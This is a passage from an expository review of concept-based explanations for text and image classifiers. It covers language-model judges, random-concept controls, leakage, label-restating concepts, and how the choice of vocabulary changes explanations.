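Participants also tried to predict the classifier's output, first from the text alone and then with an explanation. ECO-Concept's explanations raised their accuracy from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% on AG News. Part of the gain may come from reading the text a second time. The best competing method reached 96.7% on beer reviews, which is one fewer correct answer out of 60.

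The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the language model's feedback contributed. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested the feedback separately, using automated measures, and found that it made concepts more consistent and more often meaningful on most datasets. But many concepts still had no clear meaning. On the CEBaB restaurant reviews, only 60% had one, and the prediction layer still used the other eight.

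### Language models in place of readers

Sun, Wang and colleagues ran a second study to justify using language models in place of people. Participants rated how much they agreed with the models' summaries and highlights, and the average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5 on every dataset. But participants saw each summary next to three of the concept's strongest examples, with no competing summary and no texts on which the concept was inactive. A broad summary such as "mentions food" would do well in this test even if it also described texts on which the concept was inactive.

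Better evidence comes from studies in which people and models make the same judgments independently. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares a language model judge's scores with human scores for 1,200 generated texts. The paper's authors scored the texts from 0 to 2, using the same instructions as the judge and without knowing which system had produced each text. Agreement on whether a concept was present was sufficient, as measured by a form of kappa. Agreement on whether the text followed an instruction was weaker, mostly because the judge was more lenient. In 176 cases, the judge rated a relation as strong where people rated it as weak.

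Judges also seem able to rank systems. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues repeated their pairwise comparisons with people in place of GPT-4.1 and found strong agreement between the two rankings. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that a judge's scores for interpretive answers in qualitative research broadly followed the direction of human ratings but differed in size. The highest correlations, 0.63 and 0.67, were not statistically significant because the paper compared only five models.

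The evidence is worse for having a model rate how readable a single concept is. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate topics from 1 to 3. The model gave its top rating to both a topic about parsing and one about Russia, and missed subtleties in how people had interpreted the topics. A newer model might do better, but researchers already use model judges for this. *S2WTM* (2025) gave both the rating task and the intrusion task to GPT-4 instead of people, and its own topic model scored highest.

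A judge can therefore reasonably check whether a name applies to a text, and whether one method's names are better than another's on average. It is a weaker substitute for human judgment on whether people will understand a particular name. As with codebooks, a model that checks its own names can repeat its misreadings, and using models from different developers reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

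Stammer and colleagues propose that an agent name the selected concepts and test the limits of each name, and that a person then check the result. The person may also spot a shortcut, such as a concept that detects the restaurant chain's name, which would pass every test of whether its own name is accurate.

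## What accuracy shows about a vocabulary, and concepts that restate the label

The question "Would the reviewer recommend this place?" is clear, and two people who read the same review would usually give the same answer. As a concept for predicting star ratings, it would pass most tests of whether its name describes its scores, and it would make a classifier very accurate. But it wouldn't help a restaurant owner understand why her ratings were low, because it would tell her only that her customers don't recommend the place.

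Most papers on concept vocabularies use accuracy as their main evidence. The argument is that a concept bottleneck model computes the label from the concept scores alone, so if the labels are right, the concepts must capture what matters. Critics reply that a classifier can be just as accurate with meaningless concepts, and that some concepts predict the label only because they repeat it.

### Random words in place of concepts

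Two studies from 2023 replaced meaningful descriptions with random words. Both are on images and use CLIP, the model that matches images with text.

CLIP can classify a picture without training on the task by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a waffle". An earlier method had GPT-3 add details to each sentence, such as "a round shape", and averaged the similarities. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the details with random words ("foot loud") or random characters. Over eight datasets, CLIP's average accuracy was 57.34% with the class names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's details and 58.57% with the random ones. Accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching detail for each class instead of the average, which suggests that the gain came from averaging over many versions of a sentence rather than from the meaning of the details.

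The class name stayed in every sentence and accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, so a user would be wrong to take "a round shape" as the reason for the label "waffle". Meaning did help in one respect, since adding a category that all the classes share, such as "food" or "bird", raised the average accuracy to 59.47%. Combining that category with both GPT-3's details and the random words raised it to 60.21%.

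Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested a real bottleneck, in which a linear layer receives only the similarity between a photograph and each concept. In classifying 200 bird species, 512 random phrases of one to five English words gave about the same accuracy as 512 attributes from GPT-3. The result was much the same with 256 of each, but with 64 the random phrases did far worse than the attributes. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" gave lower accuracy than the random phrases in long lists and higher accuracy in short ones.

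Accuracy is therefore more informative about a short list than a long one. Yan and colleagues' method for choosing attributes reached 60.27% accuracy with 32 attributes, compared with 52.60% for 312 human-designed attributes scored by CLIP.

### How meaningless scores add up to a label

The explanation lies in how an embedding model scores concepts. Suppose a text's vector has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the label depends on z₁ alone. Two random phrases have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), so the text's scores on them are

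s₁ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

s₂ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂

A prediction layer with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 then computes 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ = z₁, the value it needs. The explanation would show two phrases with large weights, neither of them related to the label.

*VLG-CBM* proves that enough random concepts can match a classifier that uses the whole vector. The average squared error falls linearly with the number of concepts, so half the number needed for an exact match removes about half of the error. Wang and Paschke argue that random concepts are less effective in a decision tree than in a single bottleneck, because every branching point needs its own large set of them. A tree with ten branching points would need roughly ten times as many.

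Weak yes/no scores can also combine into an accurate prediction. If each of 101 concepts matched a two-way label on 55% of texts, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. Errors are rarely independent in practice, so the gain would be smaller, but each reason the reader sees would still be barely better than chance.

A score can also carry more than its concept does. Suppose none of 100 reviews mentions noise, and half of them are negative. The noise detector gives the negative reviews 0.10 and the positive ones 0.05, perhaps because angry reviews resemble complaints of every kind. Rounded to yes or no, every score is 0 and says nothing about the rating, but the decimals reveal it completely. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this kind of *leakage* as

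I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c is the yes/no concept, ĉ is the predicted score, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example, c leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the rating and ĉ leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that yes/no scores also leak, but less.

"Leakage" has a second meaning in this literature. The leakage that raters found in some of TBM's concepts was that the concepts restated the label. In the noise example, the problem is in the score rather than the concept.

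### Whether the same happens with text

No study seems to have tried random words in a concept bottleneck model for text. The nearest test is *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares ordinary sparse autoencoders for language models with versions with frozen, random parts. With simple classifiers limited to five features, the frozen versions came within 3 to 8% of the fully trained ones, so good results from a few features are weak evidence that training found meaningful ones.

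Accuracy also did not distinguish the short list of features that Stammer and colleagues selected for AG News from the full pool, although the short list's features were easier to describe.

The two-number example applies directly to text if an embedding model does the scoring, as in CB-LLM, whose lists have hundreds of concepts. Running the same classifier with random phrases would be an easy control. The risk is probably smaller when a language model answers a question about each text, because it would answer no to nearly every question about "foot loud", and a column of zeros gives the classifier no information.

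### A test in which the true concepts are known

With real data, nobody knows which concepts determine the label. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an invented task, sorting pictures of robots into two types called Glorps and Drents. A formula based on body parts determines the type. For example, a round head or a pair of antennae adds 6 points towards Glorp, pointy feet add 8 and knees subtract 3. A model given every body part would be right 99% of the time, and an ordinary neural network was right 88% of the time.

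They compared five vocabularies. The true list has seven concepts from the formula. The discovered list has the twelve concepts that annotators would write down after seeing a limited sample. Feet come in six shapes in that sample, so the list has a concept for each shape instead of one for pointy feet. The other three vocabularies are automated: the discovered list with labels from CLIP, a list written by a language model, and single words ranked by CLIP.

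The table gives accuracy in percent before and after a simulated person replaced uncertain concept scores with the true values. A *concept embedding model* gives the prediction layer a whole vector for each concept instead of one number, so the layer receives more information about the image.

| Vocabulary | Standard bottleneck, before | After | Concept embeddings, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
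| True concepts | 84.5 | 92.0 | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| Discovered | 77.6 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Discovered, CLIP labels | 71.9 | 53.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Language model's list | 72.7 | 64.1 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| CLIP's words | 74.2 | 68.4 | 83.8 | 83.7 |

Before corrections, the concept embedding model was about equally accurate with every list. Someone judging by accuracy could not have distinguished the true concepts from words ranked by an image model, and would have slightly preferred the language model's list.

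Corrections separated the lists. They lifted the standard bottleneck above the ordinary network when it had the true concepts, and made it worse with all three automated lists. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's scores with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changed no answer, yet accuracy fell by about as much as when they put in the true values. The models had been relying on the decimals, as in the noise example. (The concept embedding model barely moved on the automated lists because the procedure corrected only about 5% of the robots.)

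Corrections also cannot supply a missing concept. In the test set, 40% of the robots had a foot shape that was absent from training, so all six foot concepts were false for them. With every score corrected, the standard bottleneck was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

Selecting concepts for accuracy can even remove one that affects the label. The pictures were so small that the detector could only guess whether a robot had knees, which do affect its type. Forcing the weight on knees to zero made the classifier more accurate before corrections, so selecting for accuracy would have dropped the concept. But without the concept, the classifier gained only 1 to 2 points from corrections, compared with about 8 with it.

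These comparisons use images of robots, and real reviews are messier. Skirzyński and colleagues say their benchmarks are for diagnosing models, not ranking them, although they saw accuracy drop in the same way on two real datasets. They also released short written descriptions of the robots, including some that mention the feet without giving their shape, so others could run the same comparison on text. That would be useful because only one of the ten datasets that appear most often in the 123 papers they surveyed, CEBaB, is text, and they mark its labels as noisy, incomplete and subjective.

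### Concepts that restate the label

Random words carry no meaning at all, whereas "Would the reviewer recommend this place?" means too nearly the same thing as the label. Selection tends to favor such concepts. Suppose half of a set of reviews are positive, and three concepts get a yes at these rates:

| Concept | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recommend the place | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
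| Praises the food | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Complains about the wait | 5% | 40% | 35 points |

Any rule that rewards discriminativeness picks the recommendation first, which leaves the other concepts little to add. On its own, "praises the food" gets 27.5% of the labels wrong, 22.5 points better than guessing. With the recommendation already on the list, only 5% of the labels are wrong, so the food concept can improve accuracy by at most 5 points, and a sparse method may drop it. The resulting list would be shorter and more accurate than one made of food, service and waiting, but would explain less. A method that adds concepts until the classifier matches a black-box model would also stop sooner if the list included the recommendation.

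A concept that fairly summarizes part of a text can be hard to distinguish from one that restates the label. One test is to put "because" between the label and the concept. "She gave two stars because she waited an hour" gives a reason, while "She gave two stars because she wouldn't recommend the place" repeats the verdict. "Food quality" passes, although it sums up many smaller judgments, because a guest can love the food and still give two stars for the service. "Overall dining experience" fails because it covers everything the rating covers.

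A list of concepts can be equivalent to the label and still be informative. In their second benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues have a model check completed Sudoku boards with 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid exactly when all 27 hold, but a failed concept shows which row, column or block contains a mistake.

Whether to keep a concept that restates the label also depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know whether people recommend places they rate badly needs a concept for recommendation in the vocabulary.

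### Requiring agreement and distance from the label

In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) turn these concerns into two conditions for every concept. Two independent annotators given only the written definition must agree with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70, and the concept's correlation with the label must stay below a chosen limit.

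Their system, LFD, builds a list as follows:

1. A language model (Grok) sees texts with opposite labels and proposes concepts that explain the difference. At first it sees random groups of texts. Later it sees pairs that are similar in wording or meaning, so that the topic they share can't be the answer.
2. Each concept is either a text pattern that a program can search for, such as a final game score, or a step-by-step reading rule.
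3. GPT-4o-mini labels the texts using the definition, and DeepSeek's model labels them separately. LFD rejects the concept if their kappa is below 0.70.
4. LFD admits a surviving concept only if it improves predictions on held-out texts beyond what the earlier concepts achieve.

If two annotators each misapply a definition at a rate η, and their mistakes are independent, kappa can be at most (1 − 2η)². A kappa of 0.70 therefore also means that each annotator is wrong on at most about 8% of texts.

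Wang and colleagues ran their experiments without the correlation limit to see whether the other steps would prevent restatements of the label. The highest correlation of any LFD concept with its label was 0.59. TBM, run with GPT-4o-mini, produced at least one concept above 0.60 on four of the ten tasks, all from AG News. The highest correlation was 0.94, between the concept "mention of athlete or sports team" and the label "sports".

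The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores about 0.5. The number of concepts in each list is in parentheses. The last column is for a classifier that uses the full text embedding.

| Task | TBM | LFD | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news | 0.980 (2) | 0.885 (33) | 0.980 |
| World news | 0.830 (4) | 0.810 (23) | 0.905 |
| Business news | 0.795 (6) | 0.750 (20) | 0.855 |
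| Science and technology news | 0.835 (9) | 0.855 (26) | 0.895 |
| Sarcasm | 0.705 (6) | 0.575 (15) | 0.680 |
| Deceptive reviews | 0.605 (9) | 0.600 (22) | 0.860 |
| Consumer complaints | 0.550 (5) | 0.565 (21) | 0.600 |
| Gaslighting | 0.530 (6) | 0.605 (17) | 0.630 |
| Advertising texts | 0.540 (9) | 0.665 (22) | 0.630 |
| Loan applications | 0.700 (6) | 0.775 (3) | 0.790 |
| Average | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.782 |

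On average, LFD scored no lower than TBM despite its stricter conditions, and both methods were about 7 points behind the embedding. But LFD needed a median of 21.5 concepts and TBM needed 6, so LFD's lists take much longer to read. The results also varied widely between tasks. On sports news, TBM's athlete concept alone scored 0.972, while LFD's 33 concepts together scored 0.885. Outside AG News, no single TBM concept scored above 0.60, and LFD averaged 0.631 compared with TBM's 0.605. The scores come from one split of each dataset, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

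Neither method did well on deceptive reviews. A classifier that used just 22 words reached 0.740, well ahead of both concept lists. Wang and colleagues say that LFD suits tasks in which rules can express the difference between the classes, whereas sarcasm and deception depend on context and tone.

In a survey, 38 people rated how much each concept gave away the label, and LFD's concepts got better ratings than TBM's on all ten tasks. On sarcasm, four of TBM's six concepts got the worst possible rating, including "mock sincerity". The correlation limit would have missed them, since none of TBM's sarcasm concepts exceeded 0.60. Sarcasm is hard to detect, so even a concept that means "sarcastic" matches the labels poorly. LFD's "Standard bio template" concept for loan applications had a correlation of 0.59, though it doesn't resemble the label. Correlation measures how well a concept predicts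 the label, so checking whether the concept restates the label still requires reading its definition.

The agreement test also misses some restatements of the label. It removes vague ones such as "Is the tone ironic?", because two models will disagree on borderline cases, but "Would the reviewer recommend this place?" would probably pass. Pairing similar texts doesn't rule out that question either, because a recommendation distinguishes a good review from a bad one even when the two are otherwise alike. The fourth step would block a second restatement but not the first. LFD's results suggest that its proposals seldom restate the label, though a researcher who wants a guarantee has to set the limit or check the list herself.

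Wang and colleagues also had 194 people apply the definitions from two tasks. They agreed much more on LFD's definitions than on TBM's, with an average kappa of 0.69 against 0.27 on sarcasm and 0.68 against 0.45 on science and technology news. Much of this advantage comes from the text patterns, which always pass the test between models because a program gives the same answer every time. For five reading rules from the science and technology task, the two language models had an average kappa of 0.75, but people reached only 0.39, less than on TBM's concepts. The models evidently share some misreadings, so the 8% figure rests on a false assumption of independence.

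LFD costs $5 to $15 and takes 3 to 10 hours for 1,000 texts, compared with $1 to $2 for TBM. Wang and colleagues recommend LFD where people must be able to inspect a decision, as with loans or content moderation. They add that a published list of explicit rules is easier to evade than an embedding, because someone who knows which phrases count against a text can reword it to avoid them.

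## How the choice of vocabulary changes the explanation

Wang, Xu and Yang found LFD and TBM about equally accurate on average, but the two methods chose different concepts. So someone who asks why a classifier marked a text as sarcastic will get a different answer from each method. Researchers disagree about what this means for concept explanations in general.

Some researchers treat an explanation as a fact about the data or the model, which means there is a correct list of concepts. Feng and colleagues warn that a candidate pool without the important concepts can mislead users about which concepts are truly relevant. Others treat an explanation as relative to the list. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* presents users' ability to swap the vocabulary as a strength, for example to give students simpler concepts.

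The statistician Leo Breiman gave an argument for the second view. For many datasets, a large number of models have about the same error, which he called the *Rashomon effect*. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his example of two statisticians whose models of the same data "give different pictures of nature's mechanism".

Feng and colleagues' work shows why there may be no single correct list of concepts. They point out that even "smoking status" can be refined endlessly, for example to whether the patient has quit, or broadened to "substance use". Their proof that the search finds the best list also allows several lists to tie for best.

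### One set of ratings, several explanations

Suppose the rating of every restaurant review follows exactly from two concepts:

rating = 2 × food + 1 × service

Both scores are standardized to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rating is measured from its average. The two scores have a correlation of 0.5 because well-run restaurants tend to do both things well. The table shows the linear regression results when the researcher changes only the list.

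| Concepts on the list | Weights | Share of rating variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Food, service | 2 and 1 | 100% |
| Food | 2.5 | 89% |
| Service | 2 | 57% |
| Taste, portion size, service | 1.15, 1.15 and 1 | 100% |
| Taste, portion size, presentation, service | 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 and 1 | 100% |
| Food (scored with errors), service | 1.21 and 1.57 | 76% |
| Food, short wait | 2.12 and 0.85 | 97% |

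Omitting service from the list raises the weight on food from 2 to 2.5. Reviews that score one unit higher on food score half a unit higher on service on average, so their ratings are 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 points higher. The classifier still explains 89% of the variance, so its accuracy gives little sign that a concept is missing.

The right number for predicting ratings from food alone is 2.5, but a restaurant owner who wants to know how much better cooking would raise ratings if service stayed the same needs the 2, assuming that the formula describes causes. Abraham and colleagues measure this kind of effect directly, using edited reviews. The result doesn't depend on whether service is on the list, but it does depend on what counts as food.

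**Fineness.** Suppose food consists of taste and portion size, which matter equally and have a correlation of 0.5. The standardized food score is then (taste + portion size)/√3, so replacing food with its two parts gives each part a weight of 2/√3, or 1.15. Service had half the weight of food, but it has nearly as much weight as either part. If food had three such parts, each would get a weight of 0.82 and service would have the largest weight. The predictions are the same in all three cases.

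The contributions of food's three parts still add up to what food contributed as a single concept, so a reader can recover the original ranking by grouping them. But the reader has to decide which concepts belong together, and "value for money" could go with food or with price.

A vaguely worded or difficult question produces errors in the scores. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), point out that noise in one concept shrinks its weight and distorts the weights of the others. Suppose the researcher asks whether the food is "authentic", and the answers track food quality with random errors as large as the real differences between reviews. Food's weight falls to 1.21 and service's rises to 1.57. Service looks more important because its scores partly reflect the food quality that the noisy scores miss.

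Suppose a short wait has a correlation of 0.9 with service and is related to food only through service. A list with food and the wait explains 97% of the variance, although the wait has no effect of its own in the formula. An owner who reads this list might hire another cook to speed up the kitchen when she should have trained the waiters. This choice between correlated concepts often arises with lasso.

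Omissions are also hard to check for. The result of the erasure test in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* depends on how concepts are erased. A set of 50 concepts scored 0.875 with one erasure method but below 0.5 with two others. The score reached at least 0.75 with all three methods only at 150 concepts. A researcher who had tried only the first method would have concluded that 50 concepts were enough.

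In some designs, the network can also encode a concept that isn't on the list. Skirzyński and colleagues deliberately left one out and found that a concept embedding model still encoded it. The model made little use of it in this case, but a reader could not have learned that from the list of names.

### Explaining the same model with different data

In 2022, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* showed how much an explanation can change while the model stays the same. It used two *probe datasets*, which are collections of images with concept labels, to explain a network that recognizes 365 kinds of scene in photographs. The datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103.

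A sparse linear model, fitted separately for each dataset, predicted the network's output from the labeled objects. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included the grandstand, the goal and the ice rink with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. The Pascal explanation of "corn field" included dogs, which appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

The researchers also used each dataset to name 123 of the network's neurons. Sixty got very different names, such as one named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other pairs of names differed mainly in wording or in how specific they were, such as "plant" and "potted plant". The researchers checked whether the names differed because some neurons respond to both things, but the other dataset's concept usually scored below the threshold for a match.

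A third method represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal vectors. For 32 concepts that could be learned reasonably well from either dataset, the directions learned from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

These experiments show that the explanations depend on the probe dataset as well as the model, but they don't isolate the effect of the vocabulary because they change the images and the available labels together. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. For text, this would mean explaining a classifier of restaurant reviews with restaurant reviews, even if a set of hotel reviews has better concept labels.

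They also found that many of the concepts were harder for a network to learn than the labels they were supposed to explain. All five of the top concepts for "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were harder to detect than bathrooms. A model probably doesn't recognize bathrooms by first recognizing things that are harder to detect. A text vocabulary could have the same problem if it explained star ratings by the originality of the menu, which may be harder to learn than the rating.

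The same paper suggests a limit on how finely a vocabulary can divide things. In its study of 125 people, participants looked for each concept in a photograph and then guessed the model's answer. With 8 concepts, they recognized 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. With 32, they recognized 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. Explanations that showed ten example images and no concepts took 11.6 seconds and led to 60.0% correct guesses, only slightly fewer than explanations with concepts. The paper recommends using no more than 32 concepts. If readers can handle only about that many, dividing food into ten concepts leaves about 22 for everything else.

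The participants had little background in machine learning, and their task was to find objects in pictures. People reading a review might be able to handle more or fewer concepts.

### How much generated lists vary

A language model can give a different list of concepts each time a researcher prompts it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* measured this variation by running its whole procedure five times for CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs of 100 kinds of object. Each run queried GPT-3.5 six times per class and applied the usual length and similarity filters, which left about 17 concepts per class.

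The researchers then compared every pair of lists. They matched a concept on one list with a concept on the other if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.75, and each concept could have only one match. The overlap is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct concepts on the two lists together:

overlap = matches / (length of list 1 + length of list 2 − matches)

The average over the ten pairs was 0.48. For two lists of 100 concepts, that means about 65 matches, so roughly a third of each list has no counterpart in the other. The real agreement may be lower, because a threshold of 0.75 can match concepts that differ in meaning.

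A new concept list can change a model's explanations with little effect on its accuracy. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) regenerated the concepts for ImageNet with GPT-3 and got 4,380 instead of 4,523. Accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original list. But the explanations for two randomly chosen photographs used different concepts with different weights. Both explanations of one photograph included "wipes" and "toiletries", with different contributions.

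*Concepts in Motion* (2025) reports a similar result for videos of people making breakfast. GPT-5 wrote five concept lists that differed in length and content, but accuracy stayed fairly stable. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but it is evidence only that the predictions are robust, not the explanations. The lists probably varied more because the researchers asked for a distinct set each time.

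Running the same prompt again can also make a list look more stable than it is. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models chose sets of genes from experimental data. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each returned the same set when the prompt was repeated exactly, but small changes in wording, such as asking for a ranking instead of a selection, often changed the sets a great deal. Choosing genes differs from proposing concepts, but a researcher can easily test a vocabulary's stability in the same way, by rewording the prompt as well as repeating it.

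Starting from the data may make a vocabulary more consistent. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) had language models build category systems for software engineering in five runs per method. A method that first groups texts by their embeddings gave more consistent results, probably because it leaves fewer decisions to the language model. Sparse autoencoders also start from the data, but retraining can change their features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that GPT-5 could use the features' written descriptions alone to help predict which ones were unstable. It also found that the space the features span together is more reproducible than the individual features. Similarly, in the worked example, taste and portion size together carry the same information as food, but they are different concepts.

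### What the evidence on text shows

No study seems to have fixed a text classifier, varied the vocabulary and measured how much the explanation changed. The closest evidence is indirect. Ludan and colleagues ran TBM five times on the same restaurant reviews. The main concepts recurred, but the concept lists and the errors differed.

*Beyond Attribution* (2024) used its method, UnCLE, to explain an existing BERT classifier of film reviews through concepts. Adding a concept correlated with one already on the list lowered the explanation's fidelity, which is how well it reproduces the classifier's behavior, from 92.6% to 91.9%. The paper concludes that UnCLE is robust to correlated concepts.

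That conclusion covers fidelity but not the content of the explanation. In the worked example, putting service back on the list changes the explained variance by 11 points and cuts the weight on food by a fifth. If the researcher then added a near-duplicate of service, the fit would hardly change, but the weight on service could change. Testing whether the explanation readers see is robust would require comparing the weights before and after the vocabulary changes, and *Beyond Attribution* reports only fidelity for this experiment.

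### A theory of list size and fit

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar ask how a vocabulary affects the classifier's error. They start with an embedding model that represents both inputs and concepts as vectors of d numbers, and assume that the correct output is a weighted sum of the input's d numbers. The *misspecification*, ε, is the squared length of the part of these weights that no combination of the concepts' vectors can produce. It is 0 for a vocabulary that captures everything relevant.

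Their theorem compares the expected squared error of the concept model, R_C, with that of an ordinary linear model on the full embedding, R, when both train on n examples:

R_C = (1 − n(d − m)/((d + 2)(d − 1))) × R + n × (1/d + (d − n)/((d + 2)(d − 1))) × ε

Here m is the number of concepts. The first term favors short lists, and the second penalizes lists that leave out something relevant.

Suppose the embedding has 512 numbers and there are 100 training examples. The formula gives an error of 0.82R + 0.35ε with 50 concepts and 0.92R + 0.35ε with 300, where the misspecification ε is smaller for the longer list if it includes everything on the shorter one. The shorter list therefore has the lower error unless its misspecification exceeds the longer list's by more than 0.27R. With 400 examples, R is lower and that margin is less than half as large in absolute terms, so longer lists gain an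 advantage as data accumulates.

However, the formula cannot be exact for a classifier trained on concept scores. If the 50 concepts capture everything, ε is 0. Because the theorem assumes noise-free training labels, 100 examples are then enough to determine the 50 weights exactly, so the error should be 0, but the formula gives 0.82R. The formula is exact for a different procedure, which fits weights on the full embedding and then discards the part that the concepts cannot express. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the direction of the tradeoff than for its size.

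It also assumes that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. Embeddings of real reviews don't, because complaints about food and service tend to come together, and that correlation changed the weights in the worked example.

The experiments, which used images, agree with the direction the theory predicts. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar had GPT-4 write concepts for ten kinds of object and varied the number of concepts and training examples. Lists with fewer than 100 concepts did better when examples were scarce, and lists with more than 200 did better when examples were plentiful.

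They also show that leaving concepts out on purpose can help. In one test, most of the training photographs showed each animal, dog or cat, in one particular setting, indoors or outdoors, and the test photographs had a different mix. The researchers checked by hand that the list contained no concepts about the setting. The concept model did better than the full embedding, and its lead grew as the training data became more unbalanced. As with the restaurant chain's name, though, a concept left off the list can still affect the model through a correlated substitute.

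The best vocabulary length also depends on the prediction layer. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) trained several kinds of model on random subsets of the concepts for two image datasets. As the number of concepts grew, models with flexible layers, such as weighted sums, became more accurate, while models with logical rules became less accurate. A rule that joins conditions with "and" fails if any condition is scored wrongly. If each score is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all the scores are right 82% of the time in a rule with 10 conditions and 36% of the time in a rule with 50.

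### Reporting several lists, averaging them or fixing one

Because the explanation depends on the vocabulary, a researcher can report several vocabularies and show which conclusions hold in all of them. If the candidate pool is fixed and already scored, she may not have to rely on a few reruns. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* notes that algorithms can now list or represent all the near-best models of some simple kinds, including decision trees and generalized linear models (which include logistic regression).

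Agreement between reruns is weaker evidence. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that models trained with different random choices often rely on similar internal representations, so they may agree without having explored the alternatives. They could also all lack the same concept.

Reporting several lists means the reader no longer gets a single short answer. Three lists of 20 concepts have up to 60 names, almost twice the limit of 32 recommended in the study of participants. Several lists also don't suit decisions that require one stated reason. A bank that rejects a loan application can't usefully tell the applicant that the reason was income according to one list and employment history according to another.

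Averaging over lists, as Feng and colleagues do, means that readers no longer have a short sum they can check. Averaging the weights can also produce a number with no useful interpretation. If service is on half of the lists in the worked example, the average weight on food is 2.25, which is neither the 2 that the owner needs nor the 2.5 that best predicts ratings from food alone. It is safer to average the predictions and report the weights separately for lists with and without service.

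The third option is to **fix one vocabulary by convention**, as psychologists do with LIWC, so that different studies use the same categories. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, or even improve it. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared a general, predefined list with lists written by a language model. The general list gave 2.3 to 2.9 points higher accuracy on each of four image models, which the paper attributes to spurious and invented associations in the generated lists.

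A fixed list leaves out the effects of any concept it omits, and this can make results less comparable than they seem. Suppose diners in two towns have identical tastes, so that the formula from the worked example holds in both, and a researcher uses a standard list that contains food but not service. In one town, food and service have a correlation of 0.5, and the weight on food is 2.5. In the other they are uncorrelated, and the weight is 2. She would conclude that diners in the first town care more about food, although the only difference is that restaurants there with better food also tend to have better service. To find the mistake, she would have to add service to the list and score it in both towns.
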